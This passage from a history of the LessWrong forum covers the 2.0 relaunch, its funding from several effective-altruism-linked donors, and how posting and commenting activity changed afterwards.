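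For a time, lesserwrong.com remained the new site's main address behind the scenes. The team later corrected this in a step described in *Alert running final migration possible downtime*. Neither *Leaving beta* nor the migration announcement included any thanks to Trike.

### What a paid team cost

LessWrong 2.0 began with $90,000. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the effective altruism community, gave $80,000, and Eric Rogstad, who had helped with the site's architecture, gave $10,000. CFAR was the project's legal home and handled its accounts. The total happened to be close to the $89,000 at which MIRI had valued Investling's gift four years earlier. The new money went towards salaries for people whose main job was LessWrong, whereas Trike presumably had to fit the site around its paying clients.

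The budget soon grew well beyond that. According to the EA Forum, three large funders had supported LessWrong and Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation that now runs it, by June 2022. Open Philanthropy had given $760,000, the Future Fund $2 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund more than $2.3 million. That is more than $5 million in less than five years. Lightcone has other projects, so not all of this money went to the site, but even a quarter of it would be about $265,000 a year, three times the value of the 2013 gift.

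By May 2019 the new team had revived much of the site's activity, but commenting had not recovered. About three-quarters as many people were posting each month as in earlier years, and more new users were voting and reading while logged in than ever before. In the discussion of Said's charts in *History of LessWrong* (2018), Habryka agreed that the relaunch had a relatively minor effect on the number of comments. The new code, the salaries and the stronger moderation arrived together, so it is hard to say which brought the posts and votes back. But if the Reddit fork had been the main thing deterring commenters, more of them should have returned when it was gone.
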